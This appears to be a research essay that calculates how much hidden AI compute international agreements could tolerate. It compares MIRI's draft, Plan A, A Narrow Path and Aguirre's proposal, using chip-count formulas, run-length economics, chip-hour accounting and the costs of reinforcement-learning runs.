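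The underlying disagreement is about how fast algorithms will improve. The objector allows for a tenfold gain over the whole period. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year, which would give a tenfold gain in just over two years. If this continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP runs after about six years. Their draft restricts research in order to stop this progress. A limit of 32 or 64 chips would be safe enough if the restrictions worked perfectly, and lowering it to 16 would mostly add to inspectors' work. If the restrictions failed, none of these limits would be safe for long. The argument for 16 is that it would give some extra time if research slowed but didn't stop.

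The draft would also let the director of the technical body change the training and hardware limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. When both governments agree, this procedure avoids a long deadlock like the one over the nuclear significant quantity, but either could still veto a permanent tightening.

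### Plan A and the relative tolerance

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a year-by-year scenario with policy recommendations that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, calls Plan A. When the group announced it in July, it said the scenario describes what it thinks should happen, not what it expects. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

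Development continues in the meantime. Nearly all chips go to data centres that the other side can audit, companies publish their AI research, and the two governments together raise a shared ceiling on capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), development pauses in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts, and researchers use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed some of the scenario's text, so it is an insider's summary.

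In such a world, a secret model that is weaker than the public ones gives its owner little. A cheat becomes dangerous by overtaking the supervised work, and its chances depend on how much compute it has compared with everyone else. The scenario includes a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. At the start of 2029 the whole world has about 200 million, so the covert share is

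500,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 0.25 per cent.

About half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, so lawful researchers have roughly 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

This project has more than 30,000 times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow at an unmonitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation it would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes, so a halt on MIRI's terms would fail on the project's first day. Plan A, however, can survive a covert project of this size if its analysis is right.

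### How the covert project progresses in Plan A

A supplement to the scenario, on covert AI projects, gives the reasoning. It assumes that China competently hides chips starting a year before the deal takes effect, and that the United States is just as competent in carrying out the plan's search for existing chips. It estimates that China could then hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, a range that includes the scenario's 0.25 per cent.

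Plan A also assumes that the hidden stock can't grow, because inspectors track every new chip. As lawful developers add chips, the covert share falls each year even if nobody finds the project. If the lawful stock doubled to 400 million H100e, the covert share would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 per cent. Plan A therefore depends on a version of the argument that new chips make the old hidden ones less important, which MIRI's team rejects.

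A covert project with so little compute would also advance slowly, because researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. However, it can copy the methods of lawful developers. The plan is meant to limit this by getting most of its progress from additional chips and holding back improvements in algorithms, since a covert project can learn about a better algorithm by reading but can't get a larger data centre that way.

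According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a cheater with a hidden share of 1.5 per cent would need somewhat over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. That share is six times the one in the scenario's branch, so if the post's summary is accurate, the smaller project there should take even longer.

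Under Plan A's tolerance, the parties therefore can't count on staying ahead of a cheat indefinitely, so they must use the decade to make advanced AI safe. Plan A predicts high confidence by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and methods of checking AI workloads without exposing their contents. It also says, with less confidence, that an effort of this size would very probably have come to light by then even without such technology.

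### Is ten years too slow?

Readers have questioned whether a covert project with half a million chips would take so long. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP every 29 days. It would start with the models and methods that existed in 2029, when AI might already be doing much of the research.

The paper's answer is that compute is a key driver of progress, and the covert project has far less of it than an ordinary leading project would. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do what the world's research chips could do in one. The paper estimates a delay of only a little over a decade, which implies that it already makes a considerable allowance for copied methods and for work that needs few chips.

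Plan A makes research, including work on algorithms, public so that governments can see what developers are doing, but this also lets a covert laboratory read all of it. Plan A argues that there will be fewer breakthroughs to read about, since the plan holds them back. But the covert laboratory has no reason to hold back, and nothing in the agreement prevents it from working on methods that everyone else has given up. How far it gets depends on whether good ideas need large experiments. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader sympathetic to the plan guessed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another expected researchers to find an algorithm that could make an AI superhuman even on modest hardware. If the second reader is right, the hidden compute would be enough in absolute terms, whatever its share of the world's total.

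A comparison with the brain supports the same point. By one rough estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is the peak rate of one H100. Half a million hidden chips would then have the raw computing capacity of half a million brains. Nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as the brain works, so this doesn't refute the ten-year estimate, but that estimate assumes researchers using hidden chips won't come close to the brain's efficiency. A relative tolerance is safe only while the hidden stock is also too small to be dangerous on its own, so Plan A also needs an absolute tolerance, at a much higher level than MIRI's.

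The group treats the model as provisional. In *Plan A*, a list of further research published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) includes covert projects among the subjects that need more work. Members of the team had different intuitions about them while writing, and Larsen thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably. The ten-year figure is best read as an informed guess by a group that has thought about the problem in unusual detail. A prudent negotiator would want the agreement to survive if the true figure were five years.

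### The same 100,000 chips under a long shutdown

The scenario compares Plan A with several alternatives. One of them, Plan S, would shut down advanced AI development for much longer. Some supporters hope for more than 25 years, and one version would dismantle the industry that makes the chips. Kokotajlo has said that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs (the processors used as AI chips) would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give a real one under Plan S.

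Under Plan A, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 0.05 per cent of the world's stock in 2029, and its share would keep falling. Models trained on it in secret would trail public ones that every government could use, including for its own defence. Under a long shutdown, the best legal models would stop improving, and if the parties had also dismantled the chip industry, the hidden cluster might be the most powerful in the world. Its owner would have decades to make progress, and any progress would become a lead.

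There are two reasons to doubt that the shutdown is the more vulnerable arrangement. First, chips fail, and without factories their owner couldn't replace them. One guess is that most break after about five years of use, though nobody seems to have good figures. Second, a lead may be less useful in a world with few chips and robots. Under the shutdown, a secret AI would have to direct the building of factories and weapons almost from nothing, which other governments would probably notice. Under Plan A, it might help its owner seize a few per cent of the huge lawful data centres, in an economy already full of robots. Kokotajlo's remark is convincing about which cheat would get ahead, but it is much less certain whether that cheat could use its lead.

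Larsen reports a related criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra compute in Plan A "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly redirect the lawful chips to the research that the agreement had held back. This is a weakness of using the covert share as the only test. Doubling the number of lawful chips would halve that share without finding any hidden ones, but it would also double the compute available for a race if the deal failed.

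A variant of the plan avoids this by restricting the supply of compute while allowing algorithms to improve. In the same discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter expected the variant to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and a co-author of the original plan called it one of about five plans competitive with their own. But with a smaller lawful stock, each hidden chip is a larger share of the world's compute. If the world had 20 million H100e instead of 200 million, a covert project of 500,000 would have 2.5 per cent. The covert laboratory could also use every published improvement in algorithms. Negotiators who chose this variant would therefore need a tolerance much closer to MIRI's.

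### When the parties only want warning

Governments that aren't ready to restrict AI might still want to know what other governments are building. They could agree to report their largest training runs and let inspectors check the reports. The agreement would be meant to prevent surprise, so a hidden stock of compute would matter only if it could produce a model close to the leading ones before anyone noticed.

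Suppose A and B want to know about any run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, and expect a secret run to be discovered within 100 days. Finishing such a run in that time would take a hidden stock of about 145,000 H100e. MIRI's team considers sites of 100,000 chips easy to find, so A and B could probably trust such an agreement with the methods they have now, unless one of them divided the chips among many buildings. The same run would take more than six and a half years on the 6,000 missing chips.

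States have made similarly modest arms agreements before. Scher and colleagues note that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. MIRI's team suggests that its proposed agreement could also begin gradually. States might have ten days to declare data centres above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days to declare those above 10,000, before the rules applied to smaller clusters. Governments could stop at one of the early stages if they wanted only warning.

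Stopping at a warning agreement would create a problem if the two states later wanted a stricter one. MIRI's team warns that a gradual start gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Under a warning agreement, B could reasonably ignore A's 6,000 missing chips for years. If the two states then agreed to a halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, those chips could exceed the limit in five days, and the sales records and witnesses that might have led B to them would be several years older. Parties to a weak agreement should therefore keep a precise record of the gaps they decide to tolerate.

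A warning is also useful only if B can respond effectively. Under a halt, discovery of a covert project triggers sanctions or stronger measures. If the parties have forbidden nothing, B can only speed up its own work or demand talks, and it needs enough time for one of these to help. The 100 days in the example may be too long for that. With 50 days, B could safely ignore up to about 290,000 H100e.

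### The published limits compared

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in MIRI's draft and three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them, with rates also converted to H100e. "Regulated" means subject to licensing in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and subject to monitoring in MIRI's draft.

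| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Computing rate prohibited above | Computing rate regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100e) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100e) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100e) |

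*A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for post-training that makes a model more capable, but does not set a minimum number of operations for this requirement.

The proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000. A proposal that forbids only runs above 10^27 FLOP would allow, under licence, a repeat of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP runs in the objection to MIRI's draft. MIRI's limit would rule out even the training of DeepSeek-V3. The limits differ because their proposers disagree about how much compute is dangerous, which no experiment has settled. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would reach the lower limit in 83 minutes and the higher one in about 58 days. Either way, inspectors would have little time to detect the run, so a project on the scale that Plan A envisions would defeat any of these prohibitions.

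A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take about seven hours to exceed MIRI's training limit, just under three days to exceed the limit of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and over nine months to exceed either of the other two. A government that trusted its intelligence agencies to find a site of that size within six months could accept the last two limits, but would have to reject the first two or find some additional way to enforce them.

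The proposals also differ in how long a cluster at the rate limit would take to reach the limit on total operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the highest rate allowed by *A Narrow Path* would take about eight years to reach the prohibited training total. Under Aguirre's proposal, it would take a little over nine months. The rate limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore mostly enforce the limit on total operations by itself, because few developers would wait eight years for a model. Under Aguirre's proposal, someone would have to check how long the cluster had been training and on what. Likewise, a permitted cluster just below the regulated rate would take eight years to reach the regulated training total under *A Narrow Path* and nine months under Aguirre's proposal.

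None of the four proposals sets its limits as a share of lawful compute, although Plan A shows that a share can matter more than a count when development continues. The table also contains no tolerance, meaning an amount of compute that can acceptably go unaccounted for. The training limits restrict what a covert project may do, and the rate limits restrict how fast a cluster may calculate, but a state could own many clusters that each comply. Even MIRI's limit of 16 H100e applies to one site, not to a country's whole hidden stock.

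## From a forbidden training run to a number of chips

A tolerance for a whole country's hidden stock starts from the number of chips that could finish a forbidden run before anyone discovered them. The relation is

N = C ÷ (P × u × T),

where N is the number of chips, C is the run's total FLOP, P is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, u is the utilisation and T is the duration in seconds. The part in brackets is the work that one chip does during the run. In 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, one H100e performs

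10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 H100e. The table gives the same calculation for other runs and durations.

| Size of run | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 | 320 | 79 | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 | 260 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 482,000 | 161,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |

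The tolerance depends almost as much on how quickly a government expects to expose a covert project (the column) as on the activity limit (the row). Two governments that both want to forbid runs of 10^25 FLOP could still propose tolerances of 9,600 and 260 chips, if the first expects to expose a covert project within a month and the second within three years.

The formula assumes that the chips work as one cluster. Spreading them over several sites would slow them down. The formula also ignores memory, so some of the small clusters in the right-hand column might have too little to hold the model they are supposed to train.

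### Precision and utilisation

The value of 10^15 FLOP/s for P is realistic for 16-bit numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as the leading system of March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a combined peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 10^15 per chip. The paper also describes how developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and partly to 8-bit ones, between 2019 and 2025. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip processes them faster. If an agreement counts an 8-bit operation as one operation, as MIRI's calculation does, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves the number of chips needed.

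Here is the number of H100e needed for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days under different assumptions:

| Utilisation | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 4,300 | 2,100 |
| 40 per cent | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 50 per cent | 2,600 | 1,300 |

MIRI's assumptions correspond to the bottom right-hand entry.

Newer chips may make precision matter more. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If inspectors rated them by their 16-bit peak, a stock of Rubin chips that counted as 3,200 H100e could finish the run in about 20 days instead of 90. Inspectors could avoid this by rating each chip at the precision that makes it most useful for training.

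Utilisation is harder to estimate because it depends on the skill of the people running the cluster. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites Meta's logbook for its OPT language model. Because of hardware failures, Meta couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on a cluster of 128 servers. A covert team might do worse, with fewer engineers and no help from the chips' manufacturer. B should still assume fairly high utilisation, because it can't observe the true figure and a low guess would make it ignore too many chips. If B assumed 20 per cent and A reached 40, A could finish the run in half the time B expected.

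The effects of pessimistic assumptions multiply, however. If the covert project uses 8-bit numbers, reaches 50 per cent utilisation and trains for a year instead of 90 days, the number of chips needed for 10^25 FLOP drops from 3,200 to about 320. B would then have to look for a stock one-tenth as large, and might conclude that no agreement was verifiable. The parties would do better to agree to plan for one demanding but believable covert project than to assume the worst value for each term separately.

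### How long a run can sensibly last

Chip numbers are customarily quoted for a training run of about three months, which fits past practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts could repeat it in about 101 days. But a developer can train for longer than OpenAI did, so the choice of T needs a better justification than custom.

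Sevilla and colleagues derived a limit from economics. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline, who can buy chips now and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and train for less. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a developer who waits for a time S before a deadline D obtains total compute proportional to

e^(gS) × (D − S).

They use g = 0.281 a year, so performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Suppose the deadline is six years away. A developer who starts at once gets 6 units of compute. Waiting two and a half years gives about 7.1 units, because the better chips more than make up for the lost time, but waiting five years gives only 4.1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best run lasts 1/g, or about 3.6 years, whatever the deadline, so a developer planning a longer run would get more compute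 by starting later.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, and their rate of improvement is added to the hardware's. Sevilla and colleagues used an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. The longest sensible run then becomes 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or 1.2 years. Rising budgets would shorten it to 6.5 months, because the developer could also wait for more money. That effect is weaker if the developer can add new chips during the run. In an analysis that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, a developer who does this but keeps the same algorithm throughout should train for about 10.2 months.

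Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster growth rates for hardware and algorithms. It assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, and got a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Training times for frontier language models had not yet reached this limit on average, but they had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expected them to reach it around May 2027 (with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year since 2023, which lowers the limit to about 8 months.

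If this limit applied to covert projects, B could use the one-year column of the table and feel reasonably safe.

### Does the limit apply to a covert project?

A covert project has much less reason to wait. If inspectors track all new production, it can't exchange the chips it already owns for better ones, so the hardware term in the calculation falls to zero and only better algorithms give it a reason to wait. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the longest sensible run is about 11 months. If the agreement slows improvement to 50 per cent a year, the limit rises to two and a half years. At 10 per cent it is more than ten years, and with no improvement there is no limit.

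Even these figures assume that the chips sit idle while their owner waits. That makes sense for a company deciding when to buy, but a covert laboratory loses little by starting immediately, because if it later learns of a better method, it can start again or apply the method to the partly trained model. Sevilla and colleagues assume that a developer mostly fixes the training recipe at the start. Nesov infers from published performance curves that OpenAI and Anthropic now often continue training existing models. If so, the economic limit may be loose even for lawful companies.

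The limit on run length also depends on competition. Sevilla and colleagues argue that a laboratory whose runs are too long will fall behind rivals that start later with better tools. Under a complete halt, a secret developer has no lawful rivals. A four-year secret run would be far too slow in the commercial race of 2026, but under a halt it might produce the most capable model in the world. Under Plan A, lawful models keep improving, so a covert four-year run could be out of date before it finished. Some economic limit therefore remains under Plan A, although it lengthens as lawful progress slows.

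So 8.6 months is the wrong value for T under a halt. A covert run can still end because someone discovers it, its chips fail or the government that ordered it loses patience. B has some influence over discovery and very little over the other two. A and B's assumption of 100 days is reasonable only if they have evidence that such a secret comes out that quickly. Without that evidence, B should probably assume that the project can run for as long as its chips last.

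If chips last about five years, which is a guess, the tolerance for a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 158 H100e. For 10^24 FLOP it is about 16, the same as MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site. MIRI used different assumptions, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that MIRI's limit is less extreme than it looks to readers who assume training takes three months.

### A stock of chips has no upper limit on its output

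At the working rate, 16 H100e reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. An inspector who visited on either date would count the same 16 chips and find the site within the limit.

The same problem affects any tolerance stated as a number of chips. A and B calculated that 2,900 H100e could just reach the limit of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and set the tolerance slightly below that number of chips. If a stock of about that size stays hidden for ten years, it can perform 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 37 times the limit. Its owner could use all of this to train one model, or begin a new forbidden run every 100 days. Faster sites could complete runs much more often. Lee calculated that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month at the end of 2025.

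A tolerance can instead be expressed as chips multiplied by time. One H100e working for a year at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 790 H100e-years, whether the owner uses many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. The table compares the possible units for that run. The first two values assume a project of at most 90 days.

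| Unit | Tolerance just below | What inspectors have to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,200 H100s | How many chips are missing | Newer chips do more work, and the total grows with time |
| FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak | How many are missing, and how fast they are | The total still grows with time |
| Chip-years | 790 H100e-years | How many are missing, how fast they are and for how long | Nobody can see whether hidden chips are working |

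H100e belongs with FLOP/s in this comparison, since it is a measure of speed under another name.

Chip-years match the forbidden activity best, but B would have no usage records for hidden chips, so it would have to assume that a missing chip had been working since it was last accounted for. This will often be too harsh, because the chip may be in a box or a landfill, or may have spent those years on many small runs that the agreement allows. An uncorrected clerical error would also eventually look like a large training run, so the parties would need a procedure for closing old gaps, such as accepting the remains of scrapped chips as proof that they are gone.

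With that procedure, chip-years would give B a sensible way to treat gaps of different ages. A budget of 790 H100e-years allows a gap of 790 chips to stay open for one year, 395 for two or 158 for five. A small gap that B could ignore at the first annual inventory might deserve an investigation at the fifth, even if it had not grown.

Inspectors still need a number of chips to plan their work. It would be sensible to state the tolerance as a number of chips and a maximum duration, for example 3,200 H100e for no more than 90 days. If the number is quoted without the duration, a stock that was safe for three months could come to be accepted indefinitely.

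### Counting chip-hours at declared sites

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) made an early case for monitoring chips. Large training runs require many specialised chips, so Shavit proposed enforcing rules on training through the hardware. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Their owner would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced the model in the snapshot, and governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock of chips.

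Later researchers developed Shavit's idea of training records into a way of accounting for chip use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips have done. Verifiers check the register, in part by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, an idea for which the paper cites Shavit. The data centre must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

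The formula gives the accuracy these records need. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100e-hours. That is 7.9 per cent of a year's capacity at a site with 10,000 H100e, where a register with an error of 2 or 3 per cent would be good enough. At a site with 100,000 H100e, it is only 0.79 per cent. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e according to Epoch AI's trends page, so the run would take about 0.05 per cent of its yearly capacity, or less than five hours of full use. Large sites therefore need the most precise records, even though they are the hardest to hide.

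Scher and Thiergart also expect a state that is breaking an agreement to divide its training among many data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so verifiers may have to monitor relatively small sites. They consider limits on the connections between chips a promising remedy. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links, with external links fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. On its own, a group of 128 H100e would need over six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 226 days to reach 10^24. The measure would therefore work much better with the 10^25 limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues than with MIRI's limit of 10^24.

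Baker and colleagues add a physical check on the register. Verifiers could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done in total, then compare this with the declared work. This check also depends on utilisation, and they list as an open problem how to estimate the best utilisation that a given workload can achieve on a given cluster. At a large declared site, a modest error in utilisation can hide more compute than thousands of missing chips would provide. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100e declares that its training reaches 30 per cent of peak when it could reach 40. The owner can use the remaining 10 per cent of peak for something else, which is as much compute as 25,000 hidden H100e would provide, and enough to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than 12 days.

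### The largest training runs of 2026

All of these numbers scale with C, and negotiators will want to compare their limit with what developers already do. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists, since Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in under ten days at 40 per cent utilisation.

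It is unclear whether anyone has done it, because the leading companies usually keep their compute figures secret. Epoch AI estimates these figures from details of the hardware and data where it can. Otherwise, it often infers them from a model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in C produces an equally large error in N.

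In a rare first-hand disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). They included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that Anthropic had recommended since June that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, and acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

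The word "most" allows for larger runs. Nesov thinks the figure is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the next one, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The smaller models matter more for an agreement. A covert project would need about 161,000 H100e to repeat Grok 4's run in 90 days, but fewer than 32,000 to match one of the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP in the same time, or fewer than 7,900 if it could stay hidden for a year. To match Claude with so few chips, it would also need Anthropic's methods. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less skilled team would need more chips until it stole or worked out those methods.

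backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute, and gave Plan A as an example. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. For Plan A, the low chip count is less of a shock than it seems. The covert project in its scenario could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, so the plan never depended on making such runs impossible. The figure is more awkward for proposals that rely on a high absolute limit. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, so a government that wanted to prevent models like those of 2026 would have to rely on their licensing rules, which start at 10^25.

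McCandlish's figure includes the training that follows the main run (pre-training), according to backslashN, but many legal definitions would exclude some of it. Epoch AI points out that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data, transfer abilities from one model to another and teach models to reason, and regulations often don't count this compute. If A's and B's limit of 10^25 FLOP covered only pre-training, a project could stop pre-training just short of the limit, use as much compute again on the later stages and still comply.

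## Further training, research experiments and running models as the limiting activity

The chip counts so far assume that a covert project trains a large model from scratch. But a government that cheats will choose whichever route to what the agreement denies it needs the fewest chips. It could train a finished model further, run experiments to find better methods, or run thousands of copies of a model it already has. The tolerance has to be just below the smallest stock of chips that would defeat the agreement's purpose by any of these routes. If training from scratch takes 3,200 H100e and further training does the same damage with 500, a government could do that damage while staying within a tolerance of 3,000.

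Developers usually report this other work in chip-hours or dollars instead of FLOP, which makes the conversion simpler. Dividing the chip-hours by the hours available gives the number of chips. A job of a million chip-hours spread over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, needs about 460 chips. This calculation doesn't require a utilisation figure, because chip-hours already include the time the chips spent waiting. A cost in dollars can be converted at $2.50 per H100-hour, the price that *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses in its study of AI research ability. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for prices from $1.50 to $3.00, so the true number of chips could be up to two-thirds higher.

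### How good a model a cheat can start with

A state could avoid much of the computation needed to train a model by starting from an existing one. It could download an open-weight model, whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) are available to anyone. It could also steal the weights of a closed model, or keep a copy of one that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A project that starts with R1 avoids computation that would have occupied 1,300 H100e for 90 days.

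Much better models are now free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

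The gap is wider on some measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking and related skills, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a similar British government estimate of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public test questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to what a covert project would get.

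A covert project could therefore begin between three and ten months behind the best public models without training anything. Stolen weights could remove that lag or even put the project ahead of them, because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score with private models before they release a model that matches it.

### What further training costs

Much of the recent improvement in models comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The Chinese company Xiaomi has published unusually full accounts of one such effort. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, which has about a trillion parameters (weights), and $0.9 million for a smaller one. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming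 tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

At $2.50 an hour, $2.6 million buys 1.04 million chip-hours, or about 480 H100s for 90 days. By the usual rule of thumb, the same model's pre-training took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would need roughly 2,400 H100e in the same time. Someone who already had the pre-trained model could repeat the RL stage with a fifth of the chips needed for pre-training. With the 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts, the RL stage would take just over a week.

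Other published runs are far smaller. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs (2025)* describes an RL run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model (2026)* lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for all further training of an Indian-language model. *CantoneseLLM v2 (2026)* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage, or 2,472 including failed attempts.

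| Further training | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2.6*, larger model, RL | 1,040,000 (from cost) | 480 |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, smaller model, RL | 360,000 (from cost) | 170 |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, longest run | 100,000 | 46 |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, all stages | 53,000 | 25 |
| *CantoneseLLM v2*, main RL stage with failures | 2,472 | 1 |

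Only the Xiaomi runs come near producing the abilities that an agreement might restrict. The others show that a very low tolerance would affect many ordinary developers. They also show that a final run's chip-hours can understate the project's total. Failures added 46 per cent to the cost of the Cantonese RL stage, and the figures for the Indian model leave out discarded runs, retries and tests.

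### Why FLOP is a poor measure of reinforcement learning

Xiaomi's run looks much smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours. Each training step used about 3.2 billion tokens (fragments of text), and the team's timeline covers 30 steps. A model performs about 2 operations per parameter to generate a token and 6 to learn from one. This model uses only 42 billion of its parameters for any given token, so 30 steps come to about

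(2 + 6) × (42 × 10^9) × (96 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP,

without the grader's work. If those steps were the whole run, the chips reached less than 1 per cent of their peak.

Such low utilisation is plausible for RL, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can be trained on them. In the main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generating text took more than 80 per cent of the time for both model sizes. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and the rest of the cluster had to wait for them. Denain and Wu assume an RL utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix.

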